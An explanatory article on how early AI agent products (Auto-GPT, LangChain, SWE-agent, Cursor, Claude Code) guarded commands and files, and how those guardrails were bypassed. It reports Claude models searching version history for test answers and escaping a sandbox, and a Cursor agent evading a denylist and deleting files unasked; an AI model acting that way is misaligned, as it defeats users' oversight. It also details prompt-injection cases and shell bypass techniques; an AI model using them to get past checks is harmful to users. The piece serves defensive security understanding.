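# Improvised guardrails in early AI agent products, how they were bypassed, and what containment requires

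## How AI agents act on a computer, and what their guardrails are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, in repeated steps. Where a chatbot would give advice on fixing a broken program, an agent opens the program's files, changes them and runs the program again to see whether it works. Programmers were early users of agents. Two of the best-known products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can run on a programmer's own machine, alongside everything else stored there.

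The first agent products protected that machine with fairly simple measures. Some returned the agent to its project folder after a command moved it elsewhere. Others compared each command with a list of forbidden or permitted ones, searched its text for dangerous patterns, or stopped and asked the user. Most of these measures are guardrails, which are checks meant to recognise a bad action and stop it before it runs. Containment limits what the agent's actions can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. The two are easy to confuse because, in ordinary use, the agent leaves the wrong files alone under either one.

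### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent does when a programmer types "fix the failing tests". It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The model can't do any of this alone because it only takes in and produces text. It needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and enforces any limits.

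*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a tool call, in this case a request to run the test suite. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

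A guardrail acts after the model requests a command and before the harness runs it. The request is a line of text, and the harness must run it, refuse it or ask someone. Unless something else intervenes, the operating system runs the agent's command with the user's own permissions, exactly as if the user had typed it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the agent can run any command they could run themselves. An agent that can read the test files can therefore also read the user's private keys.

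Instructions to the model do not change this. A programmer can write "never touch the production database" in the project's instruction file, and the model will usually comply. But Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's permissions distinguishes such instructions, which shape what the model attempts, from the rules that the harness enforces. When a command is refused, the refusal can go back into the prompt like any other result, and the model may then try a different command.

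### Why one command can do many things

Many of an agent's actions go through a shell, a program that runs lines of text as commands. GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page from the manual of the widely used shell Bash, defines a Unix shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. The programming language makes it hard to judge a command by reading it.

A shell expands a command before running it, so the text the harness inspects may differ from what the shell runs. For example, the shell replaces an asterisk with the names of matching files. A file name can look like an option, and some search commands have an option that deletes files. For this reason, in the mode where Claude Code asks the user about risky commands, it asks before running such a search command with a bare asterisk, even though searching is normally harmless.

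A shell also lets a single line contain several commands. OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, gives the example of a line that marks files for saving in version control and then tries to delete the whole disk. Codex splits a line like this and judges each command separately, provided the line consists of plain words and simple connectors. If the line contains variables, wildcards, loops or other more advanced features, Codex applies its rules to the whole line as one unit.

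A command can also start other programs. Running a project's tests runs whatever code somebody put in them, and the text of the command reveals almost nothing about that code. Git, the standard version-control program, can run scripts that belong to the folder it works in, so Claude Code asks the user about a command that moves to another folder and then calls Git, although it would allow either step on its own.

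### Instructions hidden in text

The agent's prompt includes text from files, web pages and command output, so the user wrote only some of it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published some examples. Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage told the model to ignore those directions and output a silly phrase, and the model did so. Adding a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not help.

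The text can come from someone other than the person using the model. The researcher Mark Riedl put a line of white text on the white background of his academic profile page, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was a time travel expert. Bing then described him as one, according to a post by Willison excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023). A Princeton web page about the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan carries a similar request for chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output.

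*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection persists. SQL injection is an older attack in which text from, say, a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the database its instructions and data separately. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can only try to train or mark a boundary between instructions and data into it afterwards. David C concluded that a complete fix may never arrive, and recommended fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do. He also warned against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

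A successful injection can make an agent run commands, whereas a chatbot would only produce bad text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, tested this on two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They hid instructions in a file of coding conventions, like those developers download and share, then gave the assistant a normal programming task and recorded which commands it ran. Across 314 such attacks, success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. These rates are for 2025 versions of the tools running 2025 models. Newer models resist much better, but the mechanism is the same. In one case, the attacker supplied only the goal of finding cloud credentials, and the assistant narrowed the search by itself when its first attempt proved slow.

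### Where the harm starts

Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice, as when someone runs a destructive command without understanding it or tells the agent to get around a check that has become annoying.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and escape a sandbox to finish a task. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network a program can reach. External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connections, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

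The categories can overlap. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it. The prompt's setup steps included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request, a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes could not detect the attack.

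### The three lists

Most agents that use a shell sort its commands into some version of three groups, a pattern described in *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026). A denylist names commands to refuse, and an allowlist names commands that run without approval. Every other command goes to an evaluator, usually the user, who gets a prompt to allow or refuse that one action. In some newer products, a second model makes this decision instead. The denylist has priority, so a command on it never reaches the user.

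Products differ in how they prioritize these rules, which can change what runs. Claude Code checks its refuse rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow rule gets no priority over a broad one, so if a team refuses every command of its cloud provider's tool but allows the one that lists files, Claude Code still refuses the listing. Codex applies the strictest matching rule, which gives the same result. Its rules govern only commands that run outside its sandbox, and OpenAI still labels them experimental. Docker's *Permissions* documents a similar system that checks allow rules before ask rules but still checks refuse rules first.

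OpenCode, an open-source agent, instead applies the last rule that matches. The same team could block the whole tool in OpenCode, add its exception on a later line, and get its listing. It could also accidentally cancel a block by putting a broad permission below it.

Chen and Lin consider the denylist the main protection. Users approve about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data, so a command that only triggers a prompt will probably run. But a denylist rule tests only the form of a command. Chen and Lin define a rule as a yes-or-no function of the command's name and arguments, and an operation as a change in the state of the machine, such as a file being deleted. Many commands can make the same change, and the rule covers only the ones its author thought of.

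### Accidents and informed attackers

A denylist of commands may be good enough to stop accidents. A model that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will most likely use the ordinary delete command, and a rule against that command will catch it. Suppose there are twenty ways to write a deletion and the model uses the most common one 95% of the time. A denylist with that single entry stops 95% of accidental deletions, but none by an attacker who has read it, because the attacker picks one of the other nineteen.

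Anthropic's documentation tells users that a refuse rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of university lecture slides, likewise describes such rules as protection only against accidents.

A misbehaving model may not be trying to defeat a guardrail, but it is working towards a goal, and if the guardrail blocks one command, it may look for another that does the same job. More capable models make fewer simple mistakes and, in Anthropic's experience, are better at finding ways to reach a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

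Attackers can also keep trying. On a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt between them. The single-attempt rate suggests that a stray piece of hostile text is unlikely to succeed, but it understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

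Security engineers therefore judge a defence as if the attacker knows how it works. This convention is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer who held that a cipher should stay safe even when the enemy has everything except the key. Chen and Lin apply a version of it to command denylists, which have nothing like a key to protect them once their contents are known. The convention fits these lists unusually well because teams often keep them in the same repository as the source code, so that every developer gets the same rules, and if the code is public then so is the list. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub. Keeping a list private would not help much. The one built into Claude Code's automatic mode is in unpublished code, but they worked out which commands it covered by experiment.

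They also assume that the attacker can dictate the commands the agent proposes. This is a harsh assumption, since a real attacker must first get the model to follow the injected text, and current models mostly do not. It still makes sense as a test of the list itself, because a list adds little if it works only when the model is already proposing safe commands.

### Guardrails and containment compared

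A guardrail might try to protect a file of cloud credentials on a programmer's laptop by refusing any command that tries to read it. Claude Code's rules of this kind cover its own file tools and the common shell commands it recognises, but Anthropic warns that they do not cover a script that opens the file itself. Containment would keep the file out of the agent's environment, or have the operating system block access for every program the agent starts. The file would then be protected however the command was written, and whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker was behind it.

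Anthropic distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it is able to do. In practice, a guardrail is supervision if it has to recognise a bad action to stop it. Denylists and command filters (checks that judge a command from its text) work this way. So do approval prompts, which rely on a person to recognise the action, and automated reviewers, which rely on a second model. An allowlist of commands has to recognise good actions instead, but it has a similar problem, because a permitted program can often do far more than the person who permitted it intended.

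The directory reset, which puts the agent's shell back in the project folder, does not have to recognise anything harmful, but it does not contain the agent either. The next command starts in the project folder but can still name a file anywhere on the disk. A sandbox does contain the agent, and so does an egress control, which limits where a program inside the sandbox may send data.

Containment makes an agent less useful and does not remove all the risk. An agent needs access to some files, and often a network connection, to be useful, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use whatever the agent can reach. Even an agent confined to one folder can destroy the files in that folder.

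## 2023 and 2024: the first autonomous agents and their improvised limits

In 2023, Auto-GPT introduced many people to the idea of an agent working on their own computer. Its developers released the program as an experimental, open-source demonstration of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Programmers were also using libraries such as LangChain to build applications in which a model wrote code and the application ran it. Developers often added no limits to these programs, and improvised the limits they did add.

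### Auto-GPT's workspace and command list

A user could start Auto-GPT directly on their own machine with an included script. The agent could then write and run Python programs. To keep those programs away from the user's files, Auto-GPT ran them in a temporary Docker container, an isolated environment that should have had access to only the workspace folder.

OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, concerns a command introduced in Auto-GPT 0.4.1. The command took a program and a file name from the model and saved the program under that name before running it in a container. Auto-GPT did not check the name, so a name containing a path to another folder could put the file outside the workspace and overwrite any Python file there. Because Auto-GPT itself consists of Python files, an attacker who replaced one of them could have code run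 on the user's machine, outside the container, the next time Auto-GPT started.

A related flaw affected people who ran all of Auto-GPT inside a Docker container. Docker can read a container's limits, including which folders it may use, from a set-up file on the host machine. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), one of Auto-GPT's set-up files gave the container write access to the file itself. A malicious program in the container could rewrite the limits and take control of the host the next time Auto-GPT started.

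The developers fixed both flaws in version 0.4.3, and the advisories came out on 13 July 2023. For anyone who could not update, OSV recommended running Auto-GPT in a virtual machine. Both attacks worked without a flaw in Docker, because software outside the container trusted a file name or a file that the agent could control.

Auto-GPT had a separate guardrail for shell commands. Users could supply a denylist, and the program compared each command with it as text. GitLab's *CVE-2024-6091* (2024) describes a way around this check in version 0.5.1. The path to a program can be written in several ways that the operating system treats as the same, so even if a user blocked a command by its short name and its full path, the agent could still run it by writing the path differently. The developers fixed this in the source code.

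The severity scores are a bit odd. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-6091*, a copy of the official US record, gives the denylist flaw 9.8 out of 10, while OSV gives the workspace flaw 7.5. The higher score is based on the assumption that an attacker can reach the program over a network without any help from the user. In practice, the attacker would first have to influence what the agent did, and the bypass would then give them only the commands the user had blocked. The workspace flaw, despite its lower score, could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

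The US record lists the affected program as "AutoGPT Classic", the name the project gave its original agent after turning to a platform for building automated workflows.

### LangChain's code checks

LangChain is a library that developers import into their own programs. One of its components, PALChain, helped models with mathematics. Models in 2023 were unreliable at calculation but fairly good at writing short programs, so PALChain prompted the model to write a Python program that would compute the answer, and then ran it.

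*Generative AI Models* (2024), a guide to the risks for industry and public authorities, illustrates the danger with a maths website that works in this way. A visitor words a question so that the model writes a different program, perhaps one that encrypts the website's database or sends back its contents, and the server runs it. Security researchers call this remote code execution (RCE), because a stranger can run code of their choice on somebody else's machine. The attacker is a user of the website and does not need to hide instructions in a document.

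*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng et al., 2023) reports that LangChain 0.0.232, a mid-2023 version, ran PALChain's code without checking it. LangChain also ran unchecked code from its components for answering questions about spreadsheets and other tables.

LangChain's developers fixed the vulnerability reported in an early PALChain advisory, but the fix still let generated code import other Python libraries, some of which can run shell commands. OSV's *GHSA-gjjr-63x4-v8cq* (2023) recorded this bypass in October 2023 and listed version 0.0.306 as the first safe release.

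The next version of PALChain's check also failed. Python lets a program examine its own objects, and code can follow the links between them until it reaches a function that the check was meant to block. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375*, on a flaw that LangChain fixed in early 2024, lists eight special names that the check had failed to prohibit. The check had the same weakness as a denylist of shell commands, since it blocked only what its developers had thought to list.

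By then LangChain had moved PALChain out of its main library. On 21 July 2023, in *remove CVEs*, Chase (2023) began moving all the code with known vulnerabilities into an experimental package. (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.) The change covered a component that ran database queries, a function that could run Python files when loading prompts, and PALChain. Users had a week to adapt before LangChain removed the old copies from the main library. Chase promised "zero changes to functionality".

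LangChain explained the decision at the end of that month in a post called *Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental*. The library had started as a collection of experiments, only some of which raised security concerns. The company wanted a main package robust enough for production and a separate one where it could keep adding experimental features quickly. It also acknowledged that a model could produce destructive code by mistake as well as through prompt injection.

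The move made it harder for developers to install risky code without noticing, which matters in a library that other people build on. But PALChain itself was no safer, so the move did not protect visitors to a website whose developer had installed the code anyway.

The experimental package continued after this episode. Safety's vulnerability listing, *PyPi* (2023, last updated December 2025), gives 0.4.1 as the package's latest version. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that none ran on LangChain or any similar general-purpose framework. LangChain has since released its own harness, Deep Agents.

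### How common the flaw was

Several other frameworks had the same flaw as LangChain. Liu, Deng and their co-authors, who presented their study at a security conference in 2024, looked for it in eleven frameworks for building software on language models. In each framework, their tool, LLMSmith, started from the Python functions that execute text as code and traced the calls backward to functions that an outside developer would use. The researchers then checked by hand whether a stranger's input could pass through those calls and be executed.

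LLMSmith extracted 51 of these paths, and the researchers confirmed 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. The frameworks' developers acknowledged 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers. Auto-GPT 0.4.7 was the only one of the eleven frameworks with no confirmed vulnerabilities. It had two paths from a user's request to running code, but both ended in a Docker container.

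The researchers also attacked 51 web applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They first checked which applications ran code, because a model sometimes invents plausible output for a program that nobody has run. They set problems that a model would almost certainly get wrong without running code, such as computing a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of a random string. Twenty applications passed.

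The attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51. Sixteen of these allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attack on its database. An attacker could gain lasting control of the server in 14 cases, and full administrator rights as well in four of those.

The one-in-three success rate applies to applications that the researchers selected as likely to contain the vulnerable components, not to AI applications in general. The 34 failed attacks are also weak evidence of good defences, because 13 of those applications were malfunctioning and 10 could not run code at all. The attacks succeeded against 17 of the remaining 28. Liu and colleagues found only two applications that survived because their developers had isolated the code. Both ran it in the visitor's own browser, so a malicious program would never reach the server.

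Of the 16 applications that allowed remote code execution, seven could be exploited with a plain request. Another seven required a prompt worded to make the model disregard its instructions or safety training, and two required code that bypassed a restriction on what the program could do.

Two of these obstacles combined in PandasAI, a framework that answers questions about tables. Its developers wrote what they called a sandbox, which restricted the keywords and functions that the model's code could use. This was closer to a filter than to a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and an experienced attacker could escape it through features built into Python. PandasAI also wrapped each user's question in long instructions about the table, which the developers had written to get better answers. These instructions accidentally gave some protection too. They tended to distract the model from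 a short malicious request, and simple attacks often failed as a result.

Developers generally took the reports seriously. Eight of the framework teams replied within a day or two, although repairs often took much longer. The LlamaIndex team fixed the flaw in its framework, but the researchers then bypassed the fix through another library that the code could still use.

### A blocklist to keep the agent from hanging

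Some early lists of forbidden programs were not meant to stop attackers. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent for fixing real bugs in open-source software. Running on GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of the 2,294 tasks in a standard benchmark, a record at the time.

They used the word "guardrails" for features that helped the agent recover from its own mistakes. If an edit would have introduced a syntax error, the harness discarded it, showed the agent the error and prompted it to try again. On a smaller set of 300 tasks, the agent solved 18% with this check and 15% without it. Another guardrail rejected any search with more than 50 results and displayed a suggestion to narrow it, because long results would leave less room for more useful text in the model's prompt.

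SWE-agent also had a blocklist of programs it would not start, including the text editors Vim and nano. These editors wait for keystrokes, so an agent that sends a complete command and expects a complete answer can get stuck in them, although they pose no danger to the computer. Some ordinary commands open an editor without warning. CLI Agent Spec's *$EDITOR and $VISUAL Trap*, an entry in a catalogue of problems agents have with command-line tools, gives the example of saving changes in Git without supplying a message. The editor may then wait indefinitely and halt the agent.

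SWE-agent's blocklist stopped the agent from opening Python by itself, because that starts an interactive session, but let it run Python scripts. This would make no sense as a security rule, because a script can do anything an interactive session can. In the tasks the agent solved, its most common opening was to create a Python script and run it. The protection for the user's machine came from the Docker container in which the agent's commands ran.

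Counting a way around SWE-agent's blocklist as a security flaw would therefore be a mistake, since an agent that opens Vim wastes some time and perhaps fails its task. A more likely mistake is to see a blocklist in a configuration file, assume that it protects the computer, and run the agent without the container. One way to tell the two purposes apart is to ask whether an entry would still make sense if the agent were completely trustworthy, as the entry for Vim would.

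There is now less reason for such lists. SWE-ReX, a runtime that connects agents to isolated shells, lets agents use interactive programs such as debuggers. SWE-agent's much smaller successor, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. Its only built-in safety controls are limits on cost and number of steps, according to Barbaste and colleagues.

### Why developers settled for light checks

Proper isolation was available throughout this period. When OpenAI opened Code Interpreter to ChatGPT's paying users in July 2023, the model's Python code ran in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers, without internet access. A bad program could damage the files the user had uploaded to that session, but it could not affect the user's own computer. Other companies, such as E2B, offered cloud sandboxes that developers could add to their applications.

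Many developers did not use sandboxes, partly for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that a conventional sandbox is large compared with a small web application, and that strict limits can break the features users want. Auto-GPT used a separate container each time it ran code, which made it considerably less efficient. Running code in the visitor's browser protected the server, but the first visit could be very slow while the browser downloaded a whole Python system, and many Python libraries would not work there. The researchers also thought that some developers had not given security much attention. A number of the applications were experiments that barely functioned.

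For an agent on a programmer's own computer, the harder problem was giving it access to what it needed. Code Interpreter could work on a spreadsheet because the user uploaded it. An agent that repairs a large program needs the source code, the libraries it depends on and often the passwords for its test database. Someone has to put all of that into the container, which undoes part of the isolation. A list of forbidden commands takes a few minutes to write, and the agent can start immediately on the files already there. The developers of the coding agents that spread in 2025 faced the same choice, and several again began with command lists and folder checks.

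## 2025: coding agents with command lists and folder checks

In 2025, Claude Code, Cursor and similar coding agents relied on some mix of directory resets, folder checks and command lists. These guardrails work on the text of a file path or command, which the operating system or shell interprets afterwards. Many of the flaws researchers found arose because the guardrail interpreted the text differently from the operating system or shell.

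### Where the next command starts

A shell always has a current folder. If a command names a file without giving its location, the computer looks in that folder, so the same delete command can remove different files depending on the current folder.

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code runs each command in a separate process. If a command moves to another folder inside the project, the next command starts there. If it moves outside the project, Claude Code resets the working directory to the project folder and adds a line to the output to inform the model. Users can add other folders to the permitted area or choose a setting that starts every command in the project folder.

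An agent working in a folder called `shop` could run a single line that moves to the user's home folder and deletes a file there. The reset happens only after the line finishes, so the file is already gone. The reset also doesn't stop the agent from deleting the file without leaving `shop`, by using the file's full path.

The reset does prevent some accidents, because an agent that starts from a known folder is less likely to overwrite the wrong file. Other parts of Claude Code's design fit this purpose. When a slow command moves to the background, Claude Code drops any change of folder the command made and tells the model, so that it does not act on a change that never took effect. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, never carry a change of folder over to their next command. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes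 a simpler shell session that has no reset and stays in whatever folder the last command left it.

The current folder also complicates other checks. If a command line changes folder and then saves its output under a file name without a full path, the file could end up in the old folder or the new one. Claude Code asks the user when it can't determine which.

### Telling whether a file is inside the project

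A folder check is meant to keep the agent's file tools inside the project. When the agent asks to read or change a file, the harness compares the file's location with the project folder. If the file is outside the folder, the harness refuses the request or asks the user for approval.

The obvious way to write this check is to test whether the file's path begins with the project's path. Suppose a programmer called Ana keeps a web shop's code in `/home/ana/shop` and the accounts in `/home/ana/shop-accounts`, and she lets an agent work on the shop.

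| File the agent requests | Does the path begin with `/home/ana/shop`? | Is the file in the project? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/cart.py` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/shop-accounts/salaries.csv` | Yes | No |
| `/home/ana/shop/notes`, a link to Ana's diary in her home folder | Yes | No |

The salaries file passes the text test because the first 14 characters of its path match the project's path. Adding a slash to the end of the project's path before comparing would fix that case, but the diary would still pass because `notes` is a symbolic link, which points to another location, and the operating system follows it automatically. A path can also start in the project and lead out of it by using two dots, which mean the folder above.

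In a more reliable check, the operating system resolves each path to its actual location, called the canonical or resolved path. The harness then compares the two resolved paths folder by folder. The salaries file fails because `shop` and `shop-accounts` are different folders, and the link fails because it resolves to a file in Ana's home folder.

Early versions of Claude Code compared the beginnings of paths in this way, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025). To access files outside the project, an attacker had to get text into the agent's prompt and find or create a neighbouring folder whose path began with the project's full path. The folder requirement is not hard to meet, since programmers often keep an old copy of a project beside the current one under a slightly longer name. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111 and later forced everyone on a version older than 1.0.24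 to update.

Claude Code now checks both the path the agent requested and the file that path leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a refuse rule applies if either matches. This prevents a link inside a permitted folder from giving the agent access to a private key in a forbidden one. Another program could still change the link in the short time after the file is checked but before it is opened, so when a tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

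The details took a long time to get right. On a Mac, the system's settings folder, `/etc`, is a link to another folder. Before version 2.1.268, a rule blocking access to files under `/etc` did not block the same files when the agent requested them by their real location.

Path checks can also miss a protected file when the command doesn't name it, as in a search through everything in the current folder. They can also fail when the agent writes a program's full location instead of its short name. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists a change that extends the path checks on the copy and move commands to cover this case. Auto-GPT's denylist had failed over the same difference in 2024.

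Cursor's folder check was narrower from the start. It applied to creating, changing and deleting files outside the project, but not to reading them. According to Cursor's 2025 page *Agent Security*, the agent could generally read files without approval unless the user had hidden them with an ignore file. Version 3.23, released on 1 October 2026, added an option to ask before reading files outside the project, but the default setting still lets the agent read them without asking, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A user who knows only that Cursor protects external files could easily assume that it also keeps the agent from reading private ones.

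### What a command list compares

If a line passes the command lists, the harness hands the original text to the shell. The shell then removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside others. Because the harness checks the line before these steps happen, it has to predict their results to judge the line correctly.

Claude Code's documentation shows how much work the prediction takes. Some programs only run another program, for example with a time limit. Claude Code removes a fixed set of these wrappers before comparing a command with its rules, so a rule about running the tests still applies when the tests have a time limit. The set doesn't include programs that run a command inside a particular development environment. If a user gives general permission for one of these programs, the agent can run anything through it, including a command that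 deletes files.

A command can also set a variable just before the program's name. Claude Code's refuse rules ignore any such setting, so adding one doesn't get a forbidden program past them. Its allow rules ignore only settings known to be safe, so a permitted program with an unfamiliar variable in front of it doesn't match.

Rules about a command's arguments are harder to write. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to let a download program reach only GitHub. The rule misses a GitHub download if the agent puts an option before the address, uses HTTPS, or stores the address in a variable. When an allow rule misses a download, the user gets an extra prompt, but a refuse rule with the same gaps would let the download through.

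When Claude Code can't fully parse a line, it asks the user instead of treating the line as harmless. It always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. Asking is the safe way to fail, but each extra prompt adds to the annoyance that leads people to set up automatic permissions.

### Cursor's denylist

By default, Cursor's agent needed approval for every shell command. Users who found this tiresome could turn on auto-run, which let the agent run commands without approval. They could also supply a denylist of commands that would still need approval.

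In July 2025, a Cursor 1.2.1 user called tumeden reported in *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on the company's forum, that the agent had got around the denylist. The user had a long denylist so that the agent could run everything else automatically. It included npm, which installs JavaScript packages and starts many web servers, because the agent kept starting the server when tumeden didn't want it to. The agent then started the server anyway, using a command that set a variable before calling npm. Cursor probably missed npm because the command no longer began with "npm".

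There was no attacker, and the agent may not have been trying to get around the list, since programmers often start servers this way. A small, ordinary variation in wording bypassed an entry that was only meant to prevent a nuisance.

Researchers at a security company soon found more serious problems. Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (2025), published on 21 July, reported four kinds of bypass:

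- The agent could encode a command, so that its name did not appear in the text.
- It could run the command in a nested shell.
- It could write the command into a script and run the script.
- It could add quotation marks to the program's name, which the shell would remove before looking the program up.

When Backslash reported its first results, Cursor replied that users could have written better lists. They could have included, for instance, the shells themselves and the command that makes a script executable. This would have stopped some of the bypasses, but the quotation-mark bypass worked on any entry, including the name of a shell. Backslash stated as a theorem that every command on the list has infinitely many equivalents that are not on it.

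The theorem holds for a list that compares raw text. A harness could handle the quotation marks by removing them before the comparison, as the shell does. Scripts are harder, because the harness would have to read the file and predict what it does. Backslash accepted that users would not want Cursor to refuse every script that contained a forbidden word. Backslash had a commercial interest, since its article ended by recommending its own security extension, but Cursor acknowledged the findings and told Backslash that it would deprecate the denylist in version 1.3.

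That version came out later in July. In *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*, Venom noted that auto-run now used allowlists instead of denylists. Some users disliked the change. In the forum thread *Executes commands without permission*, positron complained that version 1.3.0 ran commands without approval and had deleted a file. Someone replied by pointing to the changes in auto-run and the end of the denylist.

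In another thread, *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a user wanted Cursor to ask before running dangerous commands, such as deletions, and to run harmless ones automatically, but could no longer find the setting. Someone else reported that the agent had deleted project files without asking while Cursor showed the command as running in a sandbox. This is possible because a sandbox does not protect files the agent is allowed to change. Cursor's current settings include a separate protection against automatic deletion, which does part of what these users wanted from the denylist.

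### The allowlist that replaced it

An allowlist handles unfamiliar text better than a denylist. If an attacker encodes a command or disguises its name, the result matches nothing on the allowlist, so Cursor asks the user before running it. To avoid that prompt, the attacker has to hide a forbidden command inside a permitted one.

Cursor's allowlist already had a flaw of this kind when Backslash recommended it as the safer choice. When one shell command is nested inside another, the shell runs the inner command first and inserts its output into the outer one. NVD's *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that versions before 1.3 approved the outer command without checking the inner one. An attacker who could get instructions into the prompt could therefore run any command without approval. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, which also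 dropped the denylist.

The fix was incomplete. On 29 July 2025, the security company HiddenLayer reported another way to hide a command inside a permitted one, affecting Cursor versions from 1.3.4 up to but not including 2.0. *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) traces the problem to brace expansion, in which the shell turns a compact expression into several words. Cursor's parser did not interpret the expression as the shell would, so it did not detect the hidden command. Cursor warned at the outset that a fix would take time, was still working on one in late September, and confirmed it on 5 November, more than three months after the report. HiddenLayer published its advisory three weeks later.

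NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, published on 14 January 2026, records that Cursor ran certain shell built-ins without approval even if they were not on the allowlist. Built-ins are commands that are part of the shell itself rather than separate programs. An attacker could use them, without hiding anything inside another command, to change environment variables, which are named settings that programs inherit from the shell. These settings can determine where the shell looks for a program, or which other programs it starts. A permitted command could then behave differently even though its text had not changed.

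Liu and colleagues, who tested hidden instructions on Cursor and GitHub Copilot, point out that the built-ins ran even with an empty allowlist. A user with no pre-approved commands would reasonably have expected Cursor to ask about every one. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. The company deprecated its separate "ask every time" mode in May 2026 and now recommends an empty allowlist to people who want to approve each action themselves.

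This is harder to repair than a parsing error. Even a parser that reads each line exactly as the shell does can miss the danger, because a line's effect can depend on what earlier lines did. The harness would have to track the shell's whole state or, more simply, prevent the agent from changing the important parts of it without asking the user. Claude Code now asks the user before a command changes certain special variables, even if the rest of the command only reads files.

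Cursor stopped presenting the allowlist as a security feature. By October 2025, the company stated in its documentation that it did "not consider [the allowlist] to be a security control". In HiddenLayer's advisory, Cursor described the list as "best-effort" and recommended its sandbox, then available only on Macs. By late 2026, Cursor described all its automatic modes, including a newer one in which a second model reviews commands, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

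The warning is accurate, and Cursor kept fixing bypasses after giving it. But it doesn't fully answer Backslash's argument that a protection which fails can be worse than none, because people rely on it and take fewer precautions. Someone who sees a box for trusted commands in the settings may never read the page that warns against relying on it.

### Claude Code's list of safe commands

Claude Code has a list of commands that it runs without asking the user, because they normally only read information. Three advisories describe ways to bypass this list or related checks. In all three cases, the attacker had to get text into the agent's prompt, and Anthropic sent users the fix through automatic updates.

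GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without a permission prompt. Better parsing would not have prevented this, because the commands involved were on the list. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.0.4.

It is hard to tell which commands are safe because many programs that normally just display information can do other things. The command that lists running programs has an option to print their environment variables, which often include passwords. On Windows, looking up a file on another computer can send that computer the user's login details. Claude Code now asks the user before allowing either, although it otherwise treats the command that lists running programs as safe. Part of the check for the environment variable option was added only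 in version 2.1.290.

The other two cases were parsing errors. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) describes mistakes in how Claude Code read short options and a variable that controls how the shell separates words. A command whose words were divided differently could pass the read-only check and then run code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic fixed the errors in version 1.0.93, and GitLab's entry appeared in December 2025.

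GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes a flaw that affected only people who used zsh, the default shell on Macs. Claude Code misread zsh's notation for overwriting an existing file, which let it bypass the folder check and write files outside the project without a permission prompt. Version 2.0.74 fixed the flaw. Most commands work in both bash and zsh, but an attacker can look for those that a security check gets wrong.

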